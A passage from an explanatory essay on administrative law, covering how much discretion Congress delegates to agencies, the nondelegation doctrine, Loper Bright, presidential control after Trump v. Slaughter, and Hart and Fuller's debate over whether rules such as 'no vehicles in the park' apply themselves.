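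For each law they counted the major provisions in the summary and worked out what share of them gave discretionary authority to the executive. They then checked the law for 14 kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, time limits, public hearings, required reports and a right of appeal. If *r* is the share of provisions that delegate, and *k* is the number of kinds of constraint, their index of discretion is

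*d* = *r* − *r* × (*k*/14).

A law with 40 major provisions, 10 of which delegate authority, has a delegation share of 25 percent. If it contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, the index cuts that share in half, and the law scores 12.5 percent. Scores range from zero for a law that delegates nothing to 100 percent for a law that delegates in every provision without any constraints.

The average score was only 18 percent. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and nine scored above 50 percent. Congress wrote tax laws in particular detail. Of 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, only three delegated substantive authority. Social security increases and minimum wage laws also gave officials little discretion. Scores were much higher for some laws on defense, health and the environment, including 57 percent for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966. Discretion in new laws tended to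 fall over the period, mainly because Congress attached more constraints.

The pattern also fits the worry about drift. Congress granted about 4 percentage points less discretion, compared with an average of 18 percent, when the president's party did not control both chambers. It granted more on subjects where committees held many hearings, which the study treats as a sign of complexity. It also granted more when the views of the committee handling a bill were far from those typical of its party, perhaps because other members trusted the executive more than they trusted the committee.

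These results are good evidence against the claim that Congress hands over power without thinking about it, but much weaker evidence that agencies have few choices to make, because the index weights every provision equally. The Clean Air Act's public health clause would count for no more than a clause about a minor grant program, although the whole dispute over 12 and 9 comes from that clause. An average of 18 percent across laws also does not mean that officials make 18 percent of the decisions.

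The index also lowers an agency's score for constraints such as duties to hold hearings or report to Congress, which may make the agency more careful but don't rule out any decision. Seven such duties could cut an agency's score in half and still leave it free to choose any number it liked. The index even counts the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an agency's action without passing a new law until the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1983.

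The study also scores laws as Congress passed them, and old delegations do not expire just because newer ones are narrower. The Administrator's 2024 decision rested on wording from 1970. The average new law could therefore leave officials less discretion each year while total delegated power kept growing. These problems probably affect most of the laws in the sample, so the comparisons between kinds of law are more reliable than the average itself.

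### What counts as an intelligible principle

The Constitution gives Congress all the legislative powers it grants, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass them on to anyone else. In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court explained that Congress may still leave agencies discretion to make rules, so long as its statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

The Court has used the doctrine to strike down federal delegations to agencies or the president only in 1935, when it rejected two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act. The first case was *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. The second, a few months later, was *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, in which the government had prosecuted a Brooklyn poultry business for violating a "code of fair competition". The act let trade groups write such codes for their own industries and let the president approve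 them, but it said almost nothing about what counted as fair. Epstein and O'Halloran thought in 1999 that even a modern court would probably strike the act down.

Since then the Court has been very permissive. The Food and Drug Law Institute notes that the Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, because the rest of each statute gave enough guidance. In 2001 the Court held that the Clean Air Act's wording on public health was well within the limits of its precedents.

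Opponents of broad delegation hoped the Supreme Court would change the law in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The commission runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers must pay for it. Each quarter the commission divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenues, and every carrier pays that share of its own revenue. In early 2022 the share was 25.2 percent, so a carrier with $10 million in relevant revenue owed $2.52 million. Consumers' Research, the group that sued, called this a tax and argued that Congress had to put a numerical limit on it.

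The justices rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a numerical test would give absurd results, because a statute with a very high cap and no other limits on the agency would pass, while one with strict conditions in words would fail. The statute required the commission to collect what was "sufficient" for the subsidies. Kagan read that word as both a floor and a ceiling, so the commission must raise enough to pay for the program but no more than the program needs.

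A ceiling of this kind can move, however, because the "sufficient" amount depends on which services the commission decides to subsidize. The statute requires these services to be affordable, widely used, and essential to education, health or safety. But if the commission concludes that one more service meets these conditions, the sufficient amount goes up, so Congress has limited the levy but not set its amount.

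The Court's test is less demanding than the transmission-belt ideal. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, but the agency can still choose among the many decisions within those limits.

The doctrine may still become stricter. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the three main opinions in the FCC case all stressed context and proportionality, meaning that a larger power needs more guidance, and that lower courts might develop this. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a law in the future. In the fine-particle case of 2026, the challengers argued that if the EPA may not consider costs, the statute delegates too much. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had settled the point in 2001, but the challengers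 preserved the issue for Supreme Court review.

### What *Loper Bright* moved to the judges

Courts also affect how much choice agencies have in interpreting unclear statutes. From 1984, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference, judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use "independent judgment" to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority.

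Courts must still respect an agency's choice if a statute gives the agency that choice and Congress had the constitutional power to do so. The fine-particle case involved both a choice left to the agency and a question about what the statute meant. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of the limits every five years, and the next sentence lets the Administrator "review and revise" them sooner. Industry groups argued that an early revision also needed a thorough review, and the EPA had come to agree. The judges decided the question for themselves and disagreed. Congress had left the word "thorough" out of the second sentence, and they thought requiring a full review each time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

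The judges were far more restrained in reviewing whether 9 was the right number, because Congress had left that to the Administrator's "judgment". They asked only whether he had considered the relevant factors and explained his decision. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) concludes that the ruling reaffirms the EPA's power to revise limits faster when new evidence appears. A later Administrator could presumably use the same power to raise a limit, if he could justify that on health grounds.

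Suppose the injured warehouse worker's statute covers injuries that prevent "work", and the agency reads this to mean any work at all. A court that found the word ambiguous would once have accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Now the judge must decide whether it is the best reading. If Congress has instead told the agency to define "work", the agency still chooses the definition, within any limits the statute sets.

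*Loper Bright* may not bring decisions any closer to the voters. Federal judges are unelected, like agency staff, and hold office for life. If a statute has a best reading and judges are better than agencies at finding it, the ruling helps transmit what Congress enacted. But if several readings are equally good, a judge who picks one makes a choice that Congress did not make, just as the agency did before.

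Courts can also make a delegation look more definite by reading it narrowly. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, notes that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while interpreting the commission's powers. She read each condition for a subsidy as mandatory on its own, then relied on those conditions to show that Congress had given enough guidance. This may well be the best reading of the statute, but some of the statute's definiteness came from the Court's interpretation.

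### Should Congress write the rules itself?

The law professor David Schoenbrod thinks that Congress should make these choices. In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), he argues that delegation lets legislators claim credit for a popular goal while an agency takes the blame for the burdens of achieving it, and that it separates legislators' votes from the laws people have to obey. He believes Congress could find the time to write detailed laws, and he wants the courts to enforce a stricter nondelegation doctrine to make it do so.

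The Clean Air Act illustrates his argument. A member of Congress can vote to protect public health, which hardly anyone opposes, without voting on whether the limit should be 9 or 12. Because no vote of hers settled the limit, she can tell a factory owner in her district who has to install expensive equipment that the EPA went too far, and tell a parent whose child has asthma that it did not go far enough.

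Stewart had already considered and rejected this proposal in his 1975 article. He argued that legislators often have more to lose than to gain from taking a clear position, and that legislatures are badly suited to the constant investigation and revision many regulatory problems need. He also doubted that judges had any objective way to decide how much detail was enough. A stricter doctrine would let opponents of a program keep attacking it in court, and the result would depend largely on the judge's own views. This last point is hard for Schoenbrod to answer, since his proposal would take power from unelected officials but give unelected judges a veto over statutes that elected legislators pass.

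Schuck (1999) raises a different objection in *Delegation and Democracy*. He thinks legislators already worry too much about the next election, and he sees the breadth of a delegation as itself an important policy choice. Members of Congress, regulated firms and public interest groups fight over it openly because they know how much depends on it. So when Congress gives an agency broad power, it may be doing so deliberately.

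This is true, but it only partly helps the transmission-belt ideal. If Congress chose to let the Administrator decide, he respects its choice by deciding. But the elected legislature gave him only the authority to choose, not the figure of 9, and under the ideal the source of both matters. Someone who thinks authorization is enough has adopted a less demanding theory, in which an official may choose freely as long as lawmakers have told him to choose.

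Schuck also argues that ordinary people can take part more effectively at agencies than in Congress. A person cannot see what the law will mean for her until an agency proposes a particular emission limit, and by then she may know things that the legislators did not. He adds that the courts, Congress and the White House all watch agencies closely. Participation is a good way to catch mistakes, though it leaves the old problem that well-funded groups participate most. Schuck is less convincing when he cites America's good government and economic success in the 1990s. Many things contributed to that success, and countries that did worse also had agencies with delegated powers.

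Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation to a company's decision to buy a part instead of making it. Congress delegates the work it does badly and keeps the rest. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which they cite, shows that precise statutes can serve private interests at least as well as vague ones. Congress wrote the rates itself, but industries supplied many of the numbers and used them to protect themselves. Four years later Congress let the president lower those tariffs in agreements with other countries.

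They also use airline safety to question whether detailed rules are any more democratic. Legislators and regulators both want fewer crashes at a reasonable cost. If the regulator knows much more about aircraft, a broad delegation may achieve what legislators and their voters want, while a detailed statute written by people who know less might produce something nobody wants. The argument works where everyone agrees on the goal, but it is much less persuasive for fine particles, where people disagree about how much risk to accept.

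Epstein and O'Halloran's evidence against Schoenbrod is also mixed. They argue that if Congress delegated just to avoid hard choices, it would not write such detailed laws on tax, social security and the minimum wage. But many of these laws gave voters something, such as a tax cut or a larger benefit, so legislators had good reason to take credit for the details. Epstein and O'Halloran themselves write that Congress has left administrators great leeway on the environment and health because laws there "only have a political downside". That is close to what Schoenbrod accuses Congress of doing, though they do not think it makes the resulting policy worse.

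Schoenbrod seems right that a vote for "public health" does not make legislators answerable for the number. But his remedy would make the number very hard to change, for the same reason that an agency's drift is hard to reverse. Suppose Congress had written 12 into the statute, and new studies then persuaded the Senate and the president to prefer 9 while the House still wanted 12. The number would stay at 12. Elected lawmakers would have chosen it, but they might have left office decades before the new studies appeared. That is acceptable for some standards that change slowly, but probably not where the science keeps changing, as it does for air pollution.

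A precise instruction also needs someone to carry it out. After the EPA lowered the limit, the Clean Air Act gave it until February 7, 2026 to decide which parts of the country met the new one. The deadline required no interpretation, but the agency missed it. A federal judge in California ruled in July that the EPA had broken the law (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*) and gave it until February 6, 2027 (Jones, 2026, *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*). *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported in September that the agency had appealed. Even if Congress had written the figure of 9 into the statute itself, people might still have had to sue before the agency acted on it.

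## Whose will is transmitted: the legislature's or the president's

When the EPA missed its deadline for applying the new soot limit, it disobeyed Congress. It is less clear whether the agency disobeyed the president, its other elected principal. The president's own EPA Administrator had asked a court to strike the limit down, so the president may have welcomed the delay.

The transmission-belt ideal assumes that administrators take instructions from one elected principal, or from several who agree. American agencies often have two who disagree, so the ideal has two versions. In the legislative version, an agency should transmit the statute Congress enacted, and in the presidential version, the policy of the current president.

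The same decision can be faithful under one version and unfaithful under the other. In the earlier example, the House wanted 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they agreed on a statute meant to produce 50. If the president then tells the agency to adopt 70, an agency that obeys him has strayed 20 points from its instructions under the legislative version. Under the presidential version, it has done what it should, and an agency that stuck to 50 would be unfaithful.

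### The chain from the voter to the official

Stewart's transmission-belt model belongs to the legislative version. Supporters of the presidential version argue roughly as follows:

1. Voters choose the president.
2. The president controls the officials who carry out the laws.
3. Voters can therefore hold the president responsible for what those officials do.
4. So the officials' acts answer to the voters.

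James Madison made this argument in 1789, when the first Congress was debating who could remove the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. Madison told the House that if the president had that power, "the lowest officers, the middle grade, and the highest" would all depend on the president, and the president would depend on the community. He called this "the chain of dependence". Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the speech in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which made much of the presidential version a rule of constitutional law. The injured warehouse worker could trace the refusal of her claim from the examiner through his agency to Congress, whereas Madison's chain would lead from the same examiner to the president.

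The Court had first endorsed the argument at length in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could remove certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson, by then president, fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and the postmaster sued for his pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held the statute unconstitutional. He reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone and so must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

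Lawyers call the strong form of this view unitary executive theory. It holds that because the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, he must control everyone who exercises any of it, whatever Congress has enacted.

One can favor presidential control without accepting that theory. Elena Kagan defended such control as an interpretation of statutes in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She was then a law professor who had recently worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and is now a Supreme Court justice. Clinton faced a hostile Congress for most of his time in office and pursued his domestic policies through the agencies. He sent agency heads formal directives and announced the resulting rules as his own.

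Statutes usually give a power to a named official, not to the president. On the conventional view, a president could therefore fire the EPA's Administrator but could not make the Administrator's decisions. Kagan argued that courts should usually read such a statute as letting the president direct how the official uses his discretion. She excluded independent agencies, whose heads Congress had protected from removal at will, and she accepted that Congress could withhold this power from the president in other cases too. On this reading, if the evidence supported a soot limit of either 9 or 10, the president could tell the Administrator which to pick. But the president could not order a limit of 15 on the grounds that 9 costs too much, because the Clean Air Act does not let the Administrator consider costs either.

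### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and accused neither of misconduct.

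Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which thought *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) had settled the question. That case arose after Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed much of what Roosevelt wanted the agency to do. A unanimous Court ruled against Roosevelt, upholding the limits Congress had placed on his power to remove commissioners. It described the FTC as a body of experts outside the executive branch, charged with enforcing "no policy except the policy of the law", which is a concise statement of the legislative version. On the same day, the Court struck down the poultry code in *Schechter*, denying Roosevelt a power that Congress had tried to give him.

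On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against private firms and sues in federal court under some 80 statutes. He classed all of this as executive power, which belongs to the president, and reasoned that the president must therefore be able to remove at will the people who exercise it. That keeps them accountable to the president, who is accountable to the people. Roberts wrote that the public should know whom to blame "and whom to fire" when government goes badly.

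Wilson similarly argued in 1887 that the public can judge officials only if it can tell who holds the power. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but blamed Wilson and his followers for the idea of experts whom politicians cannot control. Wilson's record supports both readings. As president he fired the Portland postmaster without the Senate's consent, but he also signed the 1914 law that protected the FTC's members.

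Roberts also denied that independent agencies escape politics. Quoting Kagan's article, he argued that a commission that need not fear the president will often defer to Congress instead. Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent. Kagan's vote was consistent with her article, which had accepted Congress's power to create independent agencies and recommended presidential control where Congress had not made an agency independent.

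Roberts's point about Congress is a fair warning to supporters of the legislative version. A statute passed by both chambers and signed by a president is an instruction from the legislature, but a committee chairman who threatens an agency's budget in 2026 speaks for himself and perhaps his committee. An agency that gives in to him is no more faithful to the statute than one that gives in to the White House.

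Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution mentions no way of removing executive officers except impeachment. She read the debate of 1789 as settling only that a president could remove an officer without the Senate's consent, not that Congress could never limit his reasons. Madison had said that an officer such as the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts replied that Madison had proposed giving the Comptroller a fixed term that the president could still cut short. Neither side's history is conclusive, but Congress had been creating commissions whose members were protected from removal at will since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted the practice.

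In response to the accountability argument, Sotomayor agreed that officials should be responsive to voters but said the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality. She quoted Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unlimited removal power would turn officers into "mere tools and creatures of the president". The president could still influence the FTC by choosing its chair, having a say in its budget and dismissing members who neglected their duties. The agency's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although the removal protections stayed in force throughout.

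### The exceptions, and what happens to the delegated power

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Court placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which had influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. It also thought that even the suspicion of political meddling with money could do great harm.

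This exception is hard to reconcile with the accountability argument. Interest rates affect nearly every voter, and if power is legitimate only when voters can punish a president for how officials use it, the Federal Reserve's power is illegitimate however long its history. The Court can answer that it was interpreting a constitution, which may contain exceptions that a theory would not. But then the unbroken chain is a rule for some agencies, not a general condition of legitimate government. Sotomayor asked why the same worry about political interference should not protect other agencies, and Roberts gave no reason beyond history.

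The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of lower-ranking officers, civil servants or the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. Madison meant his chain to reach "the lowest officers", so the Court's reasoning could extend far down the ranks.

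Gorsuch raised a problem that the majority did not address. Congress had given the independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps only because it believed that presidents could not control them. Those powers now pass to the president. Congress could take them back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to undo a grant it made by simple majority. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce the limits on delegation more strictly.

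In the numerical example, suppose an independent agency had held the policy at 50, the compromise the two chambers intended when they passed the statute. Once the president can replace the agency's members, he can move the policy to 70 and veto any bill that would move it back. He then gets everything he wanted and the two chambers lose their compromise, even though voters elected them too.

Congress has some smaller tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency acts, and the Senate could then refuse to confirm enough of them. Congress could also require a supermajority vote on a commission, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. Either device would make it harder for the president to use the agency, but also harder for the agency to carry out the statute.

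### One vote and thousands of decisions

The presidential version starts from the fact that voters choose the president, but it is much less certain what they are telling him to do. Suppose the agencies faced only twenty yes-or-no questions in the next four years. There are more than a million possible sets of answers, and a ballot with two serious candidates offers two of them. A voter who wants cleaner air and fewer rules for small banks may find that neither candidate offers both. She picks one anyway, perhaps because of his views on immigration, and her ballot doesn't show what she thinks about air pollution.

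Kagan accepted most of this. She wrote that presidential claims to a mandate "often have a tinny timbre". George W. Bush had just won the presidency with fewer votes than his opponent, and Clinton had won twice without a majority. Even a clear majority for a candidate would not show that most people supported his main policies, let alone his position on an obscure regulation.

She put more weight on what a president does after the election. He has a national constituency, so he has reason to care what most people think while governing. In his first term he wants to be reelected. In his second he still wants to get things done, help a chosen successor and leave a good name, all of which are easier with public approval.

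These incentives are strongest for decisions that the public notices. A president who bans a popular product will face complaints, but one who lets an agency tighten its test for back injuries, so that a few thousand more people lose their claims, probably won't lose any state over it. Kagan admitted that any one regulatory question has little effect on how people judge a president, and that the president may therefore favor a narrow group when deciding it.

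Her main defense was that if the president does not direct an agency's choices, someone else will, probably committee members from particular districts, interest groups or career staff. All of them have weaker ties to the national electorate than he does. This argument is good when a statute leaves the choice open but weak as a case for overriding a statute, because the alternative to the president's direction is then a law that both chambers passed and a president signed or Congress enacted over his veto.

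The argument also requires that the president control his subordinates. Kagan conceded that no president could supervise more than part of what agencies do. She often used "the President" to include his White House advisers, who are unelected. She replied that every rival for control of the agencies also relies on staff, and that the White House staff is small enough for a president to manage. That may be true of a major rule on tobacco, but it is much less plausible for the millions of ordinary decisions made by officials like the disability examiner.

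The power to fire officials is also a crude way to control their decisions. A president can use it once he knows that an official has defied him, but it does not help him find out what the official is doing. If the examiner could lose his job for granting too many claims, he might well follow the president's priorities more closely but judge medical evidence less honestly. Goodnow wanted officials who do such work to be independent of politics for much the same reason.

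Finally, voters can blame the president only if they know what he did. Kagan preferred Clinton's open directives to Ronald Reagan's practice of having the White House budget office review regulations while keeping its influence largely out of sight. A president who privately tells an agency to drop a case has all the control the argument calls for but little of the accountability. The power to remove officials at will makes them more likely to obey such an instruction, but it doesn't help voters learn about it.

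### An old statute and a new president

Supporters of the presidential version may still ask why a statute passed in 1970 should prevail over the result of an election held last year. Most of the people who elected the Congress that passed it are dead. If agencies should carry out the people's will, it seems odd to put the will of those voters ahead of the will of the people who elected the current president.

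The objection has some merit, particularly since Congress finds it so hard to change old statutes. A law can stay in force even if today's legislators would not pass it. But the voters who chose the president also chose the entire House and a third of the Senate on the same day. If they want the old statute gone, the president can ask the new Congress to repeal it. If he fails, it is usually because other people the same voters elected disagree with him. Letting him ignore the statute would give him the effect of a repeal without the votes for one.

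The objection would also undermine the president's own authority, which comes from Article II of the Constitution. Americans ratified the Constitution in 1788, and nobody now alive voted for it. If a law loses its authority as the people who voted for it die, Article II should have lost its authority long before the Clean Air Act did.

A present mandate deserves weight where the old statute leaves the choice open. The EPA's position on fine particles changed when control of the agency changed hands. Under the presidential version, this can count as the belt working properly, because voters chose a different president and got a different policy. The change is harder to explain under the legislative version, because it is hard to believe that the EPA was transmitting one unchanged instruction when it set the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter and then at 9.

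Parliamentary systems largely avoid the American problem of having two elected principals. In Britain, voters elect the House of Commons, and the government holds office only while it keeps the support of that house. Civil servants serve ministers, who answer to Parliament for their departments under the doctrine of ministerial responsibility. A government with a secure majority can usually repeal a statute it dislikes, so its policy and the legislature's instructions seldom conflict for long. Until the repeal passes, the statute binds the minister as well as the civil servant. This single chain of accountability still has weaknesses, since a minister may know no more than a president about what a junior official decided, and members of the majority party may be slow to punish one of their own.

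### Accountability through many channels

Both versions assume that accountability has to run up a chain of command to an elected official. The law professors Anya Bernstein and Cristina Rodríguez dispute this in *The Accountable Bureaucrat* (2023). They interviewed political appointees and career civil servants from federal agencies about how the agencies made decisions in practice.

Their interviewees described a network more than a chain of command. Appointees brought the administration's priorities, career staff brought knowledge of the statute, the evidence and what the agency had tried before, and the two groups depended on each other. Decisions moved among many offices, whose staff had to persuade one another, and officials dealt regularly with the people their decisions affected. Bernstein and Rodríguez argue that these habits make officials give reasons and respond to the public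 more reliably than White House control does, because that control reaches few decisions and may exclude people who ought to be heard.

The evidence is useful because arguments about the unitary executive seldom examine officials' daily work. However, the officials were describing their own work and have reason to describe it as responsible. The evidence also concerns accountability to colleagues, courts and affected firms rather than to voters. An official who has to explain a rule to these groups will probably make a better rule, but a voter who hates it still cannot remove him. Under the transmission-belt ideal, having to give reasons to many people is no substitute for carrying out the choice of someone the voters elected.

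Kagan answered an earlier form of this argument in 2001. Administrative law scholars such as Peter Shane held that accountability depends on outsiders having many points at which they can press an agency. She replied that American administration would always have many such points, and that the question was how much of the influence should be the president's. At the time, Congress could still put some agencies beyond his reach. Her reply is less reassuring after *Slaughter*, because Congress can no longer freely set the balance she wanted to adjust.

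### When the statute requires a program and the president stops it

Suppose a statute provides that a department "shall" spend $300 million this year insulating the homes of poor families, and Congress has appropriated the money. A new president, who campaigned against the program, orders the head of the department in his first week to make no grants.

Under the legislative version, she must make the grants, because Congress chose the program and the president has no more power than she does to repeal it. Under the presidential version, if it means only that agencies should carry out the current president's policy, she must stop, because he told the voters what he would do, they elected him, and she works for him.

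Most lawyers who favor presidential control would not go this far. Kagan defended the president's power to direct officials within the discretion a statute gives them, and this statute does not let them spend nothing. The president could tell the department to start with the coldest states, but not to keep the money. Even a believer in the unitary executive can say that the president alone controls the execution of the laws but must still execute them. The Constitution requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Roberts's opinion quotes a description of the president as "standing under law".

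The Supreme Court faced a similar dispute in *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Congress had told the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found they were owed. Kendall credited only part of it, and his lawyers argued that he answered to the president alone. The Court made him credit the rest, holding that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed does not imply a power to forbid their execution.

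The president can still use the power of removal to control what happens in the meantime. If the department head insists on making the grants, the president can fire her that afternoon and appoint an acting head who will not make them. The families who expected insulation would have to find someone with the right to sue, and might win after the winter is over. The president would have stopped the program for a year without having the legal power to cancel it.

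Suppose he gives a less blatant order and tells her to pause the grants for ninety days while the department checks for fraud. The statute sets no date for the first payment, and some checking is sensible, but the pause might also be a way to delay the grants until the year ends. She may help defeat the statute if she obeys, or block a lawful instruction from the elected president if she refuses. She could take either course while sincerely trying to add nothing of her own, but she first has to decide what "shall" requires of her in March.

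## Why rules do not apply themselves

The department head's trouble with "shall" came partly from serving two elected principals who disagreed. Suppose instead that a town council, the only principal, votes unanimously to ban vehicles from the park and posts a guard at the gate. The instruction is short and plain, with no phrase like "the public interest" to interpret, and no rival authority wants something else. If officials can carry out instructions mechanically anywhere, they should be able to do it here.

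The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this ordinance famous, using it in a 1958 article and again in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought the guard could turn away most traffic without hesitation, but would eventually face a case where it was unclear whether the word "vehicle" applied. A rule, he wrote, cannot "step forward to claim its own instances", so somebody has to decide whether it applies. The transmission-belt ideal assumes that the instructions and the facts together settle what an administrator should do in each case. If Hart is right, even careful drafting cannot make that assumption true.

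### Open texture

Hart called this feature of language open texture, a term he took from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In "Verifiability" (1945), Waismann imagined that the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We would not know whether to go on calling it a cat. A dictionary would not help, because people settled on how to use the word without such an animal in mind. We could add a maximum size to the definition, but another animal might be strange in some other way. Waismann concluded that no definition of such a word can rule out every possible doubt about how to apply it.

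Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a term ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with fuzzy boundaries. The disability statute is ambiguous because it covers injuries that prevent "work", which could mean the worker's old job or any job at all. Lawmakers could fix this by picking one. A ban on ball games "near" the playground is vague, and the council could fix that by writing "within fifty meters". Waismann thought more exact rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, which he described as something like the possibility of vagueness. Even the fifty-meter rule leaves open whether a playground towed into the park on a trailer counts.

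Open texture also differs from deliberate delegation. The council could have knowingly delegated the choice by banning vehicles "unless the guard considers them suitable", just as Congress left the limit on soot to the judgment of the EPA's Administrator. Open texture leaves officials with choices even when lawmakers tried to leave none, so a stricter nondelegation doctrine could not eliminate it.

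Hart used "open texture" more loosely than Waismann did, applying it to everyday doubts, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle, as well as to fantastic cases like Waismann's cat. He was more interested in why lawmakers cannot prevent such doubts, and he gave two reasons. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aims are also incomplete. The council wanted a quiet park and was thinking about cars when it banned vehicles. It has not yet considered whether a child's fun in an electric toy car is worth a little noise, so the guard cannot find the council's answer by reading the rule more carefully.

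Courts have many rules about how to read rules, which lawyers call canons of interpretation. Hart argued that the canons cannot settle such cases by themselves, because they are also general rules in general terms and need interpreting. If a canon requires the guard to prefer the reading that best serves the ordinance's purpose, he still has to decide what the purpose is and which reading serves it.

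### A bicycle, an ambulance and a truck on a pedestal

A family car is easy. It is a vehicle, it is what the council was worried about, and the guard sends it away.

A bicycle is a harder case because it has wheels and carries a person, but is quiet and has no engine. The guard should probably let the cyclist in if the council mainly wanted peace, but probably not if it mainly wanted to protect toddlers from collisions. The council may well have wanted both without ranking them. He could ask what its members intended, but that helps only if they had a shared intention about bicycles.

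Hardly any English speaker would deny that an ambulance is a "vehicle", though Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it as an example of a dispute over what the word covers. The doubt is instead about whether the guard should enforce the ban while a man is having a heart attack by the pond. Another law may exempt emergency services. If none does, the guard can let the ambulance in only by breaking the rule as written or by reading into it an exception that the council did not write.

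Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, added the truck in his 1958 reply to Hart. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it would be an eyesore and appeal to the ban on vehicles. Fuller argued that we have to ask what the ban is for, because thinking harder about the word "vehicle" will not settle the dispute. He thought we also ask this about the family car, but so quickly that we don't notice.

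In another of Fuller's examples, a law punishes anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man is sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a delayed train, and has begun to snore. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the first man is guilty under the wording alone. Fuller thought a judge could let the first man go, fine the second, and still claim to be faithful to the law.

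If Fuller is right, his view is a more serious problem for the transmission-belt ideal than anything Hart wrote. The guard would be judging the rule's purpose every time someone came to the gate, even when he turned away the family car.

Hart answered in *The Concept of Law* that people could not use general words to communicate unless there were familiar cases in which nearly everyone applied them the same way. A newcomer who doesn't know why the town bans vehicles still knows that a family car is a vehicle. Hart later conceded part of Fuller's point in the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays. He wrote that whether a rule applies is a different question from whether its words cover the case, because a rule's obvious purpose can settle what its words leave open.

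The concession seems right, but it does not make mechanical execution possible, because purposes have open texture too. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, the memorial is harmless, but if it is meant to keep the park green and free of machinery, the memorial is what the council wanted to prevent. A guard who consults the purpose must therefore interpret it as well as the words.

### Does any rule fix its own application?

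Some philosophers make the much more radical claim that no rule settles any case by itself, even in arithmetic. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a paradox in which "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can interpret a rule so that anything we do agrees with it. Saul Kripke developed the paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

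Suppose a man has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We ask him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" the man has always meant a different function, which Kripke called "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the man has done fits quus as well as addition. If he meant quus, he should now answer 5. He may reply that he learned to add by counting two heaps together, but Kripke's skeptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The skeptic concludes that no fact about the man's mind or past makes 125 the answer he meant. We can only point out that other people accept that answer.

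This argument is a poor basis for the case against mechanical administration because it casts equal doubt on every rule, and so cannot explain why some rules leave officials more choice than others. If it works, the guard has no better grounds for turning away a car than a bicycle, and a clerk who adds two benefit payments is as free as an Administrator setting a limit on soot.

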